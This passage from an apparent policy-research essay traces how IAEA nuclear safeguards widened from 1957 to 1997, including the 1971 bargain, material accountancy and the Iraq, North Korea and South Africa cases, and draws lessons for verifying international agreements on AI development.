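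Daley adds that developers can now give models new abilities without a new training run, by letting them compute for longer when they answer. He also doubts that better instruments always make agreement easier. Records of computing use may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's computing base. A government that fears this will hand over less data, leaving its rival with more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand deeper access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also lets them learn more from the same data. Daley still recommends joint testing of monitoring methods before negotiating positions harden, so his warning is against relying on instruments alone.

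Downs and colleagues discuss a case that shows how much the choice of what to inspect can matter. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then began to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive, but shipowners complied almost perfectly because port authorities could detain any ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the ship's operator about $20,000 a day.

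Inspecting equipment in port worked better than trying to police the pollution itself, so outcome checks are not always stronger. But governments knew that the tanks reduced pollution. The case supports checking a step instead of a result when the step is known to work, and AI safety procedures don't yet meet that condition. The improvement also came from changing what governments checked, not from widening the old checks on discharges.

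The best argument for the build-up view against the instruments-first case is that people who want instruments first also start small. The Lowy Institute proposes voluntary pilots in data centres. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, and note that arms control has historically developed in stages. Instruments have to be tested at sites whose owners let researchers in.

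A computing cap also leaves open the question about safety procedures. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreed on which methods work. Inspectors who only count chips would not collect records that could help identify those methods.

### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to four questions.

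1. **Did nuclear verification get stronger through practice or through failure?** On the build-up view, reforms should draw on what inspectors had learned, and some should come before any scandal. On the entrenchment view, the rules should stay put until something goes badly wrong. Both could be partly right, if a failure made governments want stronger inspections and experienced inspectors knew how to carry them out.

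2. **Does an early ability to detect cheating help to bring about an agreement?** Instruments-first writers think it does, and the test-ban network is their main historical example. Daley's account of spying and doubt gives a reason why it might do the opposite. To settle the matter, one would need to know whether governments relied on the network when they decided what to accept, or had already decided on other grounds.

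3. **Does politics explain both?** If so, early inspections and early instruments would appear mainly where governments already wanted an agreement, and would seem to have caused what those governments were going to do anyway. The best test would compare agreements made in similar political conditions, some with weaker predecessors and some without.

4. **Do checks on AI procedures lead towards outcome checks?** Nuclear history can say little about this, because inspectors could measure uranium and plutonium from the start. The answer depends on what AI inspectors would get to see and record. The politics-first view is of least help here, since a government can want an informative test very much and still not have one.

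## How the IAEA's legal right of access changed, 1957 to 1997

Governments wrote the IAEA's most sweeping right of access into its founding statute, which entered into force in 1957, before the agency had inspected anything. In 1971 they restricted what inspectors could routinely see at a plant, but required many more plants to admit them. Some inspection rights did widen from one agreement to the next, but this history only partly fits the idea that nuclear verification became strong through practice.

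### Access to everything, at very few plants

Article XII of the IAEA's statute lets the agency send inspectors into a state that has accepted safeguards on a nuclear project. The article, as reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), gives them "access at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose work involves the safeguarded material, equipment or plants. This right extends as far as inspectors need to account for the material and check that nobody is using it for a military purpose.

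Despite these broad words, Article III of the statute limits safeguards to supplies that the IAEA provides or arranges and anything else that states ask it to inspect. The IAEA must also respect states' sovereign rights and the terms of its agreements with them. An inspector could therefore look into everything connected with a supplied reactor but had no right to enter one that the state had built for itself, unless the state asked for inspections.

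Some countries that exported nuclear technology carried out their own inspections before the IAEA did. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, recount that exporters made buyers promise to use the technology peacefully, and that some sent inspectors to measure the material and take samples home for analysis. These countries later began to hand the work to the IAEA.

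In 1959 the IAEA adopted its first safeguards procedures, for a single Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. Its staff used that experience to draft general rules, and the Board of Governors approved a full system in January 1961. *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), better known as INFCIRC/26, covered reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal output, the nuclear material they used or produced, and small research facilities.

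INFCIRC/26 set out a safeguards routine similar to later ones. The state had to keep records for at least two years and send the IAEA regular reports. Inspectors examined the plant, audited the records, tested the instruments, and measured and sampled the nuclear material. If an accident put material at risk, or more of it went missing than was normal for the plant, the state had to tell the IAEA within 48 hours. States with very little material had lighter duties. For example, a state with no more than a kilogram of plutonium in peaceful use owed one routine report a year and received no routine inspections.

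Practical work under these rules began in 1962 in Japan, Finland and the Congo, and at four reactors that the United States had volunteered. One of the four was the power plant at Piqua, Ohio, according to an IAEA account from the time.

### Adding one kind of plant at a time

INFCIRC/26 contained a promise to review the rules after two years in light of experience and new technology. In February 1964 the Board extended the rules to larger reactors, as the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) records. A year later it approved a revised system, INFCIRC/66. According to Willrich, a legal scholar who studied how the rules developed, no Board member dissented.

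In 1966 the Board added rules for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 it added rules for plants that convert nuclear material or make it into fuel. The IAEA's complete text, *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), still has no special procedures for enrichment plants, which raise the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium and can make material for a bomb.

These extensions are good evidence for the build-up view. In seven years, the IAEA went from rules for small reactors to rules for much of the nuclear industry by reviewing and revising its procedures on a schedule, without a scandal to force the change. But demand also played a part. Carlson and colleagues explain that more states were buying or building nuclear plants, and that supplier countries increasingly wanted the IAEA to inspect what they sold. Each extension took effect only where a state signed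 an agreement that included it.

Inspectors' rights depended on how much nuclear material a plant handled. Under INFCIRC/66, the IAEA measures this in "effective kilograms", which count plutonium at its full weight and enriched uranium at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 4 percent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms. For a reactor, the IAEA takes the largest of three figures: the material present, the amount used in a year, and the amount of plutonium or similar material the reactor could produce in a year. The IAEA may make no routine inspections of a reactor with up to 1 effective kilogram. It may make one a year if the reactor has more than 1 and up to 5, and one more for each further 5 effective kilograms, so a reactor with 60 receives at most twelve a year.

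Above 60 effective kilograms, inspectors have a right of access at all times. This covers any reactor able to make 70 kilograms of plutonium a year, whatever fuel it holds. For reprocessing plants, the right applies at 5 effective kilograms a year. Where inspectors have this right, they may also arrive without notice if effective safeguards require it, under procedures that the state has agreed to. INFCIRC/66 therefore kept much of the force of Article XII at the largest plants.

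The IAEA gave up some authority over plant design in 1965. Under its earlier safeguards rules, INFCIRC/26, it approved a design only if the plant would not further a military purpose and inspectors could do their work there. Under the 1965 rules, INFCIRC/66, it reviews a design for the "sole purpose" of checking that it can apply safeguards effectively.

### How material accountancy works

Inspectors can rarely watch every gram of nuclear material, so they rely on accounts, much as a shop relies on stocktaking. This method, called material accountancy, divides a plant into areas where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. At intervals the operator also measures everything inside. The book stock is the last measured stock plus what has since come in, minus what has gone out. The difference between the book stock and the next measured stock is called "material unaccounted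 for".

The following balance is for an invented plant that handles plutonium.

| Entry | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, measured | 120.0 |
| Plus receipts, as the sender stated them | 80.0 |
| Minus shipments | 75.0 |
| **Book stock** | **125.0** |
| Minus the amount by which the plant's measurement of the receipts fell short of the sender's | 0.3 |
| **Adjusted book stock** | **124.7** |
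| Closing stock, measured | 124.1 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **0.6** |

The missing 0.6 kilograms need not mean that anyone has taken plutonium. Some may be stuck in pipes, and every measurement has an error. Suppose that the errors in the four measured quantities are independent, with a standard error of 0.3 percent each. The standard error of the whole balance is then

√(0.36² + 0.24² + 0.225² + 0.372²) ≈ 0.61 kilograms.

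Chance would produce a gap of about 0.6 kilograms, but a gap of 2 kilograms would be more than three standard errors, and inspectors would want an explanation.

The IAEA's glossary sets the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms. At this plant, the loss of that much would stand out. At a plant twenty times as large with equally good instruments, the standard error would be about 12 kilograms, so the loss of a bomb's worth could be hidden by ordinary measurement error. Very large plants therefore need seals, cameras and more frequent measurement to support their accounts.

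Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors can check the operator's figures by making their own measurements, watching staff take samples and obtaining duplicates, and testing the instruments. The IAEA then states how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is.

Accountancy is the clearest case of practice carrying over into later law. Under INFCIRC/26, states were already sending the IAEA accounting reports and had to report unusual losses. INFCIRC/153 made accountancy the main safeguards method for a state's entire nuclear industry and required each state to run a national accounting system that the IAEA could check. The method had the same gap on a larger scale, because a plant that a state has never declared has no opening stock, receipts or balance for inspectors to check.

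### The bargain of 1971

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, required each member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. Coverage had already begun to widen in 1967, according to *IAEA safeguards* (Aparo, 2022), when Latin American and Caribbean countries agreed on a treaty banning nuclear weapons from their region. Mexico then asked the IAEA to inspect all its nuclear activities, and the agreement took effect in September 1968. Carlson and colleagues note that this agreement took its content from the IAEA's existing rules, INFCIRC/66. A willing state could therefore place everything under inspection without new rules, and the same inspectors could use the same methods at more sites.

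Most states were unwilling to accept those terms. In April 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to every IAEA member, to advise on the agreements that the NPT required and to work out who should pay. Nearly 50 states took part, and the committee finished in March 1971 after 82 meetings.

Under earlier agreements, an industrial state without nuclear weapons had received a reactor or fuel in return for letting inspectors see them. The treaty would require it to open its whole civil nuclear industry to inspection, but would place no such duty on the nuclear powers, whose companies might be its competitors. Its government had reason to worry that inspections would cost money, interrupt production and expose commercial secrets.

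Several clauses of INFCIRC/153 deal with cost. The IAEA must use random sampling and concentrate on material that a state could readily turn into weapons. It has to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication, and it pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request. The drafters also set ceilings on routine inspection, in days on which one inspector spends up to eight hours at a plant:

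- for each reactor, 50 inspector-days a year;
- for each other plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, 30√*E* inspector-days a year, where *E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms, and never less than 450;
- for most other plants, 100 + 0.4*E* inspector-days a year.

Because of the square root, doubling a plant's size raises its maximum inspection time by only about 41 percent once it is above the minimum. A reprocessing plant with a throughput of 900 effective kilograms would get at most 900 inspector-days a year. At eight hours each, that is 7,200 hours, too few to keep one inspector there around the clock. Under INFCIRC/66, the IAEA had a right of access to such a plant at all times.

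Other clauses protect secrets. A state can ask inspectors to examine sensitive design information on its premises instead of sending it to Vienna. It can ask the IAEA to draw a separate accounting area around a confidential process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without seeing the process. It can also object to individual inspectors, although the Board may take up repeated refusals.

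The most important restriction is that routine inspections give inspectors access only to the records and to "strategic points", which the IAEA selects when it examines the plant's design and lists in a detailed arrangement with the state. The IAEA defines these as the locations that together provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions. At a fuel plant, they might include the store where material arrives, a few tanks and scales, and the store for finished fuel, but inspectors would have no routine right to enter a workshop between them.

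The idea that inspectors should follow the flow of nuclear material with instruments at certain strategic points predates the committee. Carlson and colleagues list it among the guiding principles of the NPT, so before the detailed negotiations began, governments had already agreed to a form of inspection that would intrude less on industry.

INFCIRC/153 gave inspectors less legal access to each large reactor than INFCIRC/66 had. Under INFCIRC/66, they could enter at all times and, where necessary, unannounced. Under INFCIRC/153, they normally give a week's notice, visit only the strategic points and work within the annual ceiling. The IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice, chosen at random, but whenever practicable it must tell the state in advance roughly when to expect them. Both sets of rules also require the IAEA to keep inspections to the minimum it needs, so inspectors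 did not necessarily use their full rights at large reactors before 1971.

States also made a narrower promise under INFCIRC/153. INFCIRC/26 and INFCIRC/66 bar any military use of the items they cover. The NPT bans only nuclear explosives, so under INFCIRC/153 a state may withdraw material from safeguards for another military use, such as submarine fuel. The state has to agree arrangements with the IAEA and declare that the material won't be used in a bomb. INFCIRC/153 also applies only to nuclear material, whereas agreements based on INFCIRC/66 can also cover supplied equipment and heavy water (a liquid used in some reactors).

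In return for these concessions, the IAEA gained the right and duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all peaceful nuclear material in a state. The drafters rejected a proposal to limit this right and duty to the material the state reported. Until the IAEA and the state have specified the strategic points, inspectors checking the state's first declaration may also go wherever that declaration, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present.

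### Special inspections

Under INFCIRC/153, if the IAEA considers the information it has from a state inadequate, it may seek a special inspection, which can include places beyond the strategic points used for routine inspections. Inspectors could in principle have used this power to reach a secret plant.

Special inspections date from 1961, when INFCIRC/26 entitled the IAEA to make one if a state's report of a loss or an unusual transfer called for it, or if something unforeseen required immediate action. Under INFCIRC/66, inspectors could likewise act at once and inform the Board afterwards. These inspections were quick but limited to the material and plants covered by the agreement.

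The 1971 drafters widened the grounds for inspection and the places the IAEA could inspect, but made the power slower to use. The IAEA has to consult the state, and can get access to additional locations only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree about the need for access, the question can go to the Board and then to an arbitral tribunal. In urgent cases, the Board can call on the state to act without delay. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, and report this to the Security Council.

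So a special inspection needed either the consent of the suspected state or a political decision by other governments. Someone also needed a reason to suspect a particular place, and inspectors who saw only the strategic points of declared plants were unlikely to find one on their own.

### Access beyond the declared material

After the discoveries in Iraq, governments negotiated the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which each state could add to its existing agreement. The protocol requires a state to declare much more than its nuclear material. The state must describe every building on a nuclear site, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, its plans for the next ten years, its exports of specified equipment, and manufacturing work that could support a secret programme, such as making rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

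Inspectors can then ask for "complementary access". They may go anywhere on a nuclear site. They may also visit uranium mines, which every earlier text had exempted, and plants that the state has taken out of service. They may ask to visit declared workshops and research centres to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. Normally they must give 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. But during a routine inspection of a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

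INFCIRC/540 also allows environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect samples of soil, water, air or vegetation, and laboratories test them for traces of nuclear work. The earlier texts had let inspectors sample the nuclear material itself, which required knowing where it was. Environmental samples can reveal work the state has not declared, and inspectors may ask to take them at any location the IAEA specifies.

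This access has limits too. The IAEA may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If a state cannot let inspectors into a workshop or a location chosen for sampling, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as samples from an adjacent location. The state can also ask for "managed access", which protects secrets but must still let inspectors settle their question. The IAEA cannot sample whole regions until the Board approves the method, so governments granted this right before they had agreed on how to use it.

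The table summarises the legal position under each text.

| Text | What it covers | What the state declares | Where inspectors may go | Notice | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, 1957 | IAEA-supplied items and anything states submit | Operating records and progress reports | All relevant places, data and people | None stated; access "at all times" | No separate rule |
| INFCIRC/26, 1961 | Supplied or submitted items; reactors under 100 megawatts (larger ones from 1964) and small research facilities | Designs, material accounts, plant operations | Safeguarded plants and material | Under separate rules for inspectors | Nuclear material |
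| INFCIRC/66, 1965–68 | Supplied or submitted items, with rules for more kinds of plant | Designs, material accounts, plant operations | Safeguarded plants and material; largest plants at all times | Under the rules for inspectors; none at the largest plants where necessary | Nuclear material |
| INFCIRC/153, 1971 | All nuclear material in peaceful use | All such material, and the design of plants that hold it | Strategic points and records on routine visits; more on initial and special inspections | 24 hours or a week for routine visits; some unannounced | Nuclear material at key points |
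| INFCIRC/540, 1997 | Wider nuclear activities, in addition to an existing agreement | Also buildings, research, mines, manufacturing, exports and plans | Any place on a site; other declared places; locations the IAEA chooses for sampling | 24 hours; two hours or less during a visit to the site | Also surfaces, soil, water, air and vegetation |

### What the drafters kept, gave up and added

The drafters of each new text kept much of the old one. Records, reports and inspections appear in every version from 1961, as do the duties to protect industrial secrets and to ask only for what the job requires. Carlson and colleagues trace the terms "facility" and "diversion" in the modern agreements back to INFCIRC/26. They also describe how negotiators could introduce a measure in one INFCIRC/66 agreement and then adopt it in others. Seals and cameras spread this way, and the drafters of INFCIRC/153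 made them a standard complement to accountancy. Without this earlier work, the committee that negotiated INFCIRC/153 would probably have needed more than nine months.

The largest change, the extension of safeguards to all peaceful nuclear material, came from the NPT. Governments could have accepted or refused this duty whatever inspectors had learned in Japan or Finland, so early practice does not explain it. The existing system may still have influenced the treaty. The treaty's drafters wanted to prevent the diversion of "nuclear energy" but applied safeguards only to nuclear material, and Carlson and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that this was what the IAEA could verify at the time. If so, experience made the duty practicable but also kept it narrow, because inspectors checking material had less reason to look at research or equipment that involved none.

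In 1971, ten years after INFCIRC/26, governments gave inspectors weaker rights at large reactors and reprocessing plants and made special inspections harder to start, in exchange for wider coverage. This is a problem for the build-up view, which predicts that inspectors who already have some access will find it easier to get more. Inspectors can gain new places to visit and lose access inside the old ones in the same negotiation.

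The 1997 protocol fits the build-up view better, because its new rights depend partly on old ones. The two-hour rule is useful because inspectors are already on the site under the earlier agreement. They also know the plant and its records, which helps them notice a building that does not match the declaration. But the duty to declare research that does not involve nuclear material, and the right to take environmental samples at places the IAEA chooses, have no real predecessor in the texts of the 1960s. States also had to consent again, and 144 had brought a protocol into force by the end of 2025, according to the NPT Briefing Book.

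Some of the growth in 1997 also restored earlier rights. The right to enter any building on a nuclear site gave inspectors back part of the access to "all places" that governments had written into the statute about forty years earlier. The right of access now covers many more sites, but inspectors must still give notice and reasons, and must usually keep to working hours.

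## Iraq, North Korea and South Africa: why the IAEA began to look for undeclared activity

The Additional Protocol of 1997 came six years after inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. Before the Protocol existed, inspectors also caught North Korea in a false declaration and thoroughly checked South Africa's, in both cases under agreements that followed the 1971 model. So although the failure in Iraq appears to be what strengthened the system, thirty years of practice may have helped too.

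### What inspectors checked in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It had declared two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel, all at the Al Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors went there twice a year. Thome, who worked on the inspections that followed the 1991 Gulf War, wrote in the IAEA's bulletin that the agency knew nothing about Iraq beyond what it had learned on these visits.

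In late November 1990, almost four months into Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, the IAEA announced the result of another inspection. According to a minister's summary in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, inspectors had accounted for all the material under safeguards. The minister's statement seems to have been correct. Iraq had declared the uranium it bought from Niger and Portugal, and had not misused it.

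The assurance might not have held for long, even for declared material. In 1995 the IAEA reported that Iraq had admitted planning to turn reactor fuel into metal, the form a bomb needs, by April 1991. The project was already behind schedule when air raids ended it in January. Inspections took place twice a year, so the next one after November could easily have fallen after the April date.

### What they missed, and why

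The fullest account of the failure is *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history that Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared for the US government. In undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment, and run machines that enrich uranium with magnets. Elsewhere, Iraq had a uranium conversion plant, two large plants for magnetic enrichment, sites for developing and building centrifuges, and a plant for designing and making nuclear weapons. Some of these facilities were not yet working.

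Rosenthal and colleagues blame the rules for part of this. Routine inspections covered only agreed strategic points, so an inspector at a Tuwaitha reactor had no ordinary right to enter the building next door. A state also had no firm duty to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Iraq had three large plants in advanced construction that had not reached that point. Iraq did not have to report workshops that made enrichment equipment, because they held no nuclear material, and its foreign suppliers did not have to report what they sold.

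The rules also left out uranium at an early stage of processing. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate from its own deposits and fed it to the secret conversion plant. Iraq did not have to report this material to the IAEA because it was not yet pure enough to make fuel or to enrich. A hundred tons would contain between 500 and 600 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, so even if the enrichment plants had captured only half, Iraq would have had enough for about ten bombs.

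The IAEA also did less than the rules allowed. It had a continuing right to re-examine the design of a declared plant but rarely used it. It could ask for a special inspection beyond the strategic points, but officials had come to see such requests as confrontational, and the only special inspection before 1993 was at the invitation of Romania's new government. The IAEA also did not systematically study published information. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that it tacitly relied on governments' intelligence services to find any hidden plant and report it. Governments did not do so, even in the year before the war, when some were intercepting Iraqi purchases for the centrifuge programme, though the intercepted goods may not have pointed to any particular site.

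The attitude behind this was older. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Board expressed continuing confidence in safeguards. Gruemm, who ran the safeguards department, wrote in the IAEA's bulletin that it was clearly not the inspectors' task to speculate about a state's intentions. He compared them to airport guards, who have to treat every passenger as a possible carrier of weapons. This was a reasonable principle for an agency that needed governments hostile to one another to cooperate with it. But airport guards check only the people who come through the checkpoint, and most of Iraq's programme was outside safeguards.

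More information might not have been enough. At least one government already suspected Tarmiya, the site of one of the magnetic enrichment plants, before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on such a tip in 1990, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

A later IAEA article claims that if inspectors had had the powers of the Additional Protocol, Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for Tuwaitha, where inspectors were present and could have asked to see other buildings. But Iraq might then have moved the work elsewhere. It developed its centrifuges at Rashdiya, in the northern suburbs of Baghdad, and claimed until 1995 that it had done so at Tuwaitha. The IAEA had long suspected the truth, but Iraq maintained this claim through four years of inspections far more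 intrusive than any the protocol allows.

### What the post-war inspections found

In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear holdings and let in inspectors with sweeping rights. David Kay, who led some of the inspections, describes Iraq's response in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. On 19 April Iraq stated that it had no prohibited nuclear materials. Eight days later it acknowledged only what it had reported before the war and a peaceful research programme at Tuwaitha.

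The IAEA set up an Action Team to run the inspections. Thome describes the team as starting with an empty office and an urgent task, but it could use the IAEA's technical staff and laboratories. Governments supplied most of the early leads. They told the first inspection team to search Tarmiya for enrichment, although they expected centrifuges there, and they guided the second to places where Iraq was hiding its magnetic equipment. The sixth team, whose visit a UN timeline dates to late September 1991, followed a government's lead to a store of documents about the weapons programme.

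In Iraq the IAEA also used environmental swipe samples for the first time, and laboratories analysed them particle by particle. Only intelligence services had used the technique before.

Inspectors sometimes did better by talking to people. The inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls in an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, that the Iraqis had moved spent reactor fuel to pools on a farm during the bombing and that satellites missed it. He says the inspectors learned where it was through long discussions with an Iraqi official who was under orders not to reveal anything. This is one participant's memory, told many years later, but it describes a skill that inspectors can learn on routine visits to ordinary plants.

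### North Korea's declaration

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the government sent the IAEA its first list of nuclear material soon afterwards. It also disclosed a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was in fact a large plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. The government said it had separated plutonium only once, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements, and obtained less than 100 grams.

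Inspectors could test that claim by analysing the plutonium. As plutonium decays, other elements build up in it at a known rate. Chemical separation removes them, so a laboratory can estimate how long ago the separation took place. The IAEA analysed plutonium samples, and swipes from the sealed boxes in which workers had handled the material. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the results pointed to several rounds of separation. North Korea might therefore have had considerably more plutonium than it admitted.

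The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures near the separation plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. The waste would have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made. When inspectors asked to see the sites, the government replied that they were military and had nothing to do with the plant. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, formally requested a special inspection, was refused, and took the matter to the Board. Its members had never seen intelligence used like this, and Rosenthal and colleagues describe them as "stunned to silence" by the images.

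On 25 February 1993 the Board declared access to the two sites essential and urgent. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board reported the country to the Security Council for breaching its agreement. The Council also called on North Korea to comply, but it did not. Talks between North Korea and the United States eventually produced a deal to freeze the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision.

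The North Korean case is good evidence that early inspection agreements can help later. The IAEA's right to check a state's first declaration and its power to request a special inspection of an undeclared place both dated from 1971. Inspectors found the contradiction by measuring material and comparing the result with the state's account, as they had long done, but with a technique they had first used in Iraq the previous year. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* calls the evidence from sampling incontrovertible.

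But the evidence came from a plant that North Korea had declared, so the IAEA had not shown that it could find a secret plant far from any declared one. An outside government had found the two waste sites. The agreement was enough to expose a false declaration, but when the IAEA first demanded a special inspection against a state's will, it did not get one.

### South Africa's openness

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and concluded a safeguards agreement that September. It had run uranium enrichment plants outside safeguards for years. The IAEA's General Conference, where all member states meet, asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. Inspectors had to measure the uranium in the country's stores and also work out how much its plants had ever produced, to see whether the declared stock matched.

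South Africa's government let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary and take environmental samples, but its initial report left out the weapons programme, which it had already dismantled and arguably did not have to disclose. Inspectors investigated a shaft built for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site. Their questions about these places and about gaps in the uranium accounts contributed to the government's decision to reveal the programme in 1993.

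Rosenthal and colleagues write that South Africa had built and dismantled six weapons. A participant, in an account from SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts seven explosive devices. After the disclosure, inspectors interviewed former managers and workers, and the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to its team. The agency found no indication that South Africa's inventory was incomplete.

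Inspectors in South Africa and North Korea asked the same question at about the same time, under the same model agreement. South Africa wanted other governments to believe that it had given up the bomb, so it gave more access than the agreement required. North Korea refused to show two buildings. The difference supports the politics-first view that a government's aims matter more than inspectors' formal rights, at least in determining how much inspectors get to see.

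The two cases also taught the IAEA what checking for completeness involves. An inspector interviewed for a PNNL oral history took part in 15 inspections in Iraq and, during the same period, in the work on South Africa's enrichment plants. He says Iraq, South Africa and North Korea were all important in forming the stronger safeguards that followed.

### Programme 93+2

The IAEA began with powers it already had. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to carry out special inspections, though it expected them only on "rare occasions". It also asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A year later it set up a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear material and equipment. IAEA officials had wanted much more, including reports on domestic production and checks that exported equipment had reached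 the declared plant. Governments objected to the cost and doubted that such checks would work, and the officials dropped them.

Blix then asked a standing group of outside safeguards experts, which he had enlarged from 14 members to 20, to re-examine the system. In April 1993 they recommended environmental sampling and wider use of information from outside the inspections. They also suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments had just signed. Later that year the IAEA launched Programme 93+2, a two-year project to test these ideas and work out their cost and legal basis. Its core staff were a manager, six task officers, and representatives of the legal and external relations divisions.

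The programme ran field trials of environmental sampling in 12 countries, and specialised laboratories examined the results. Germany had doubted in 1993 that the method was reliable. In early 1995 the IAEA reported that samples taken at or near a nuclear site could be a powerful way to detect undeclared work there. It drew no conclusion about sampling at long distances, which inspectors would need to find a plant they had no reason to suspect.

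The trials probably mattered legally as well. INFCIRC/153 allows inspectors to use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible", and the IAEA cited this clause as its authority for sampling. Once the trials had shown that sampling worked, the IAEA could use this 1990s technique under agreements that states had signed years earlier.

In March 1995 the Board agreed that comprehensive safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations. The IAEA then divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures that existing agreements already allowed, such as sampling wherever inspectors had access, remote monitoring, and the study of published information and commercial satellite images. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority, such as wider declarations and access to places without nuclear material.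 Which measures needed new authority was open to argument. In February 1995 IAEA officials had held that existing agreements gave inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site, but governments later wrote that right into the new protocol.

IAEA officials advised against interpreting the old agreements even more broadly, because each was a contract with a state that the IAEA could not reinterpret alone. They also rejected voluntary permission as a basis for Part 2, since a state could withdraw it. Each state would therefore have to sign a new agreement.

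Governments objected to Part 2 for several reasons. Developing countries feared that it would take money from the technical help they received. India worried that inspectors would become "police on the prowl". Brazil pointed out that one of its nuclear plants bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become subject to inspection. Most states without nuclear weapons wanted the nuclear powers to accept new duties too. By mid-1995 the IAEA had removed several items from the proposed declaration, including nuclear research at universities and the nature of military or industrial sites near nuclear plants.

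The United States wanted the Board to adopt the draft protocol at once, but in June 1996, after twelve hours of debate over two days, the Board sent it to a committee open to all member states, known as Committee 24. The committee worked from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved the protocol in May 1997. Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer, was its principal author, according to Mayhew and colleagues.

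Rosenthal and colleagues give much of the credit to American pressure, which included a call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl that overcame Germany's reluctance. They were writing for the US government and may overrate the American role. They also credit Blix and his staff, and the nuclear powers' willingness to accept some of the measures for themselves.

The main measures came from several places.

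| Measure | Where the idea or method came from | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Special inspections at undeclared places | INFCIRC/153 | Existing agreements |
| Early notice of new plants | IAEA staff, after Iraq | Changes to each state's detailed arrangements, from 1992 |
| Environmental sampling | Governments' intelligence services | Existing agreements where inspectors already had access; the 1997 protocol elsewhere |
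| Satellite images and other outside information | Governments, companies and publications | Existing agreements, though some states objected |
| Reports on exports of equipment | Lists drawn up by supplier countries | Voluntary from 1993; a duty under the 1997 protocol |
| Access to every building on a nuclear site | The IAEA's experience at Tuwaitha | The 1997 protocol |
| Access arrangements that protect secrets | Partly the Chemical Weapons Convention | The 1997 protocol |

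The two techniques best able to reveal hidden work, sampling and satellite imagery, came from outside the IAEA. Twenty years of routine inspection had not produced them, which is a problem for the view that weak checks build up into strong ones. The IAEA contributed by testing the techniques openly in many countries and getting governments to accept the results as evidence. No single intelligence service could have done that, since other governments would have had to take its word.

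### Which habits helped and which hindered

Bytchkov and Carlson call the old approach the facility-level concept. Inspectors planned their checks plant by plant and drew a conclusion for each accounting area, and the IAEA's annual report covered all the material under safeguards. No one had to ask whether the plants in a country made sense together, or whether one seemed to be missing.

Findlay's *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* investigates how the IAEA's organisational culture may have contributed to the failure in Iraq. In Bytchkov and Carlson's account, national regulators and plant operators had learned the same standard list of checks as the inspectors, which makes a bad habit harder to change. A director can retrain and recruit staff, as the IAEA did when it hired people who knew about centrifuges, weapons and information analysis, but nobody can do that for every regulator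 and operator in the world. Bytchkov and Carlson date the start of the wider change to about 2000, nine years after the discoveries in Iraq.

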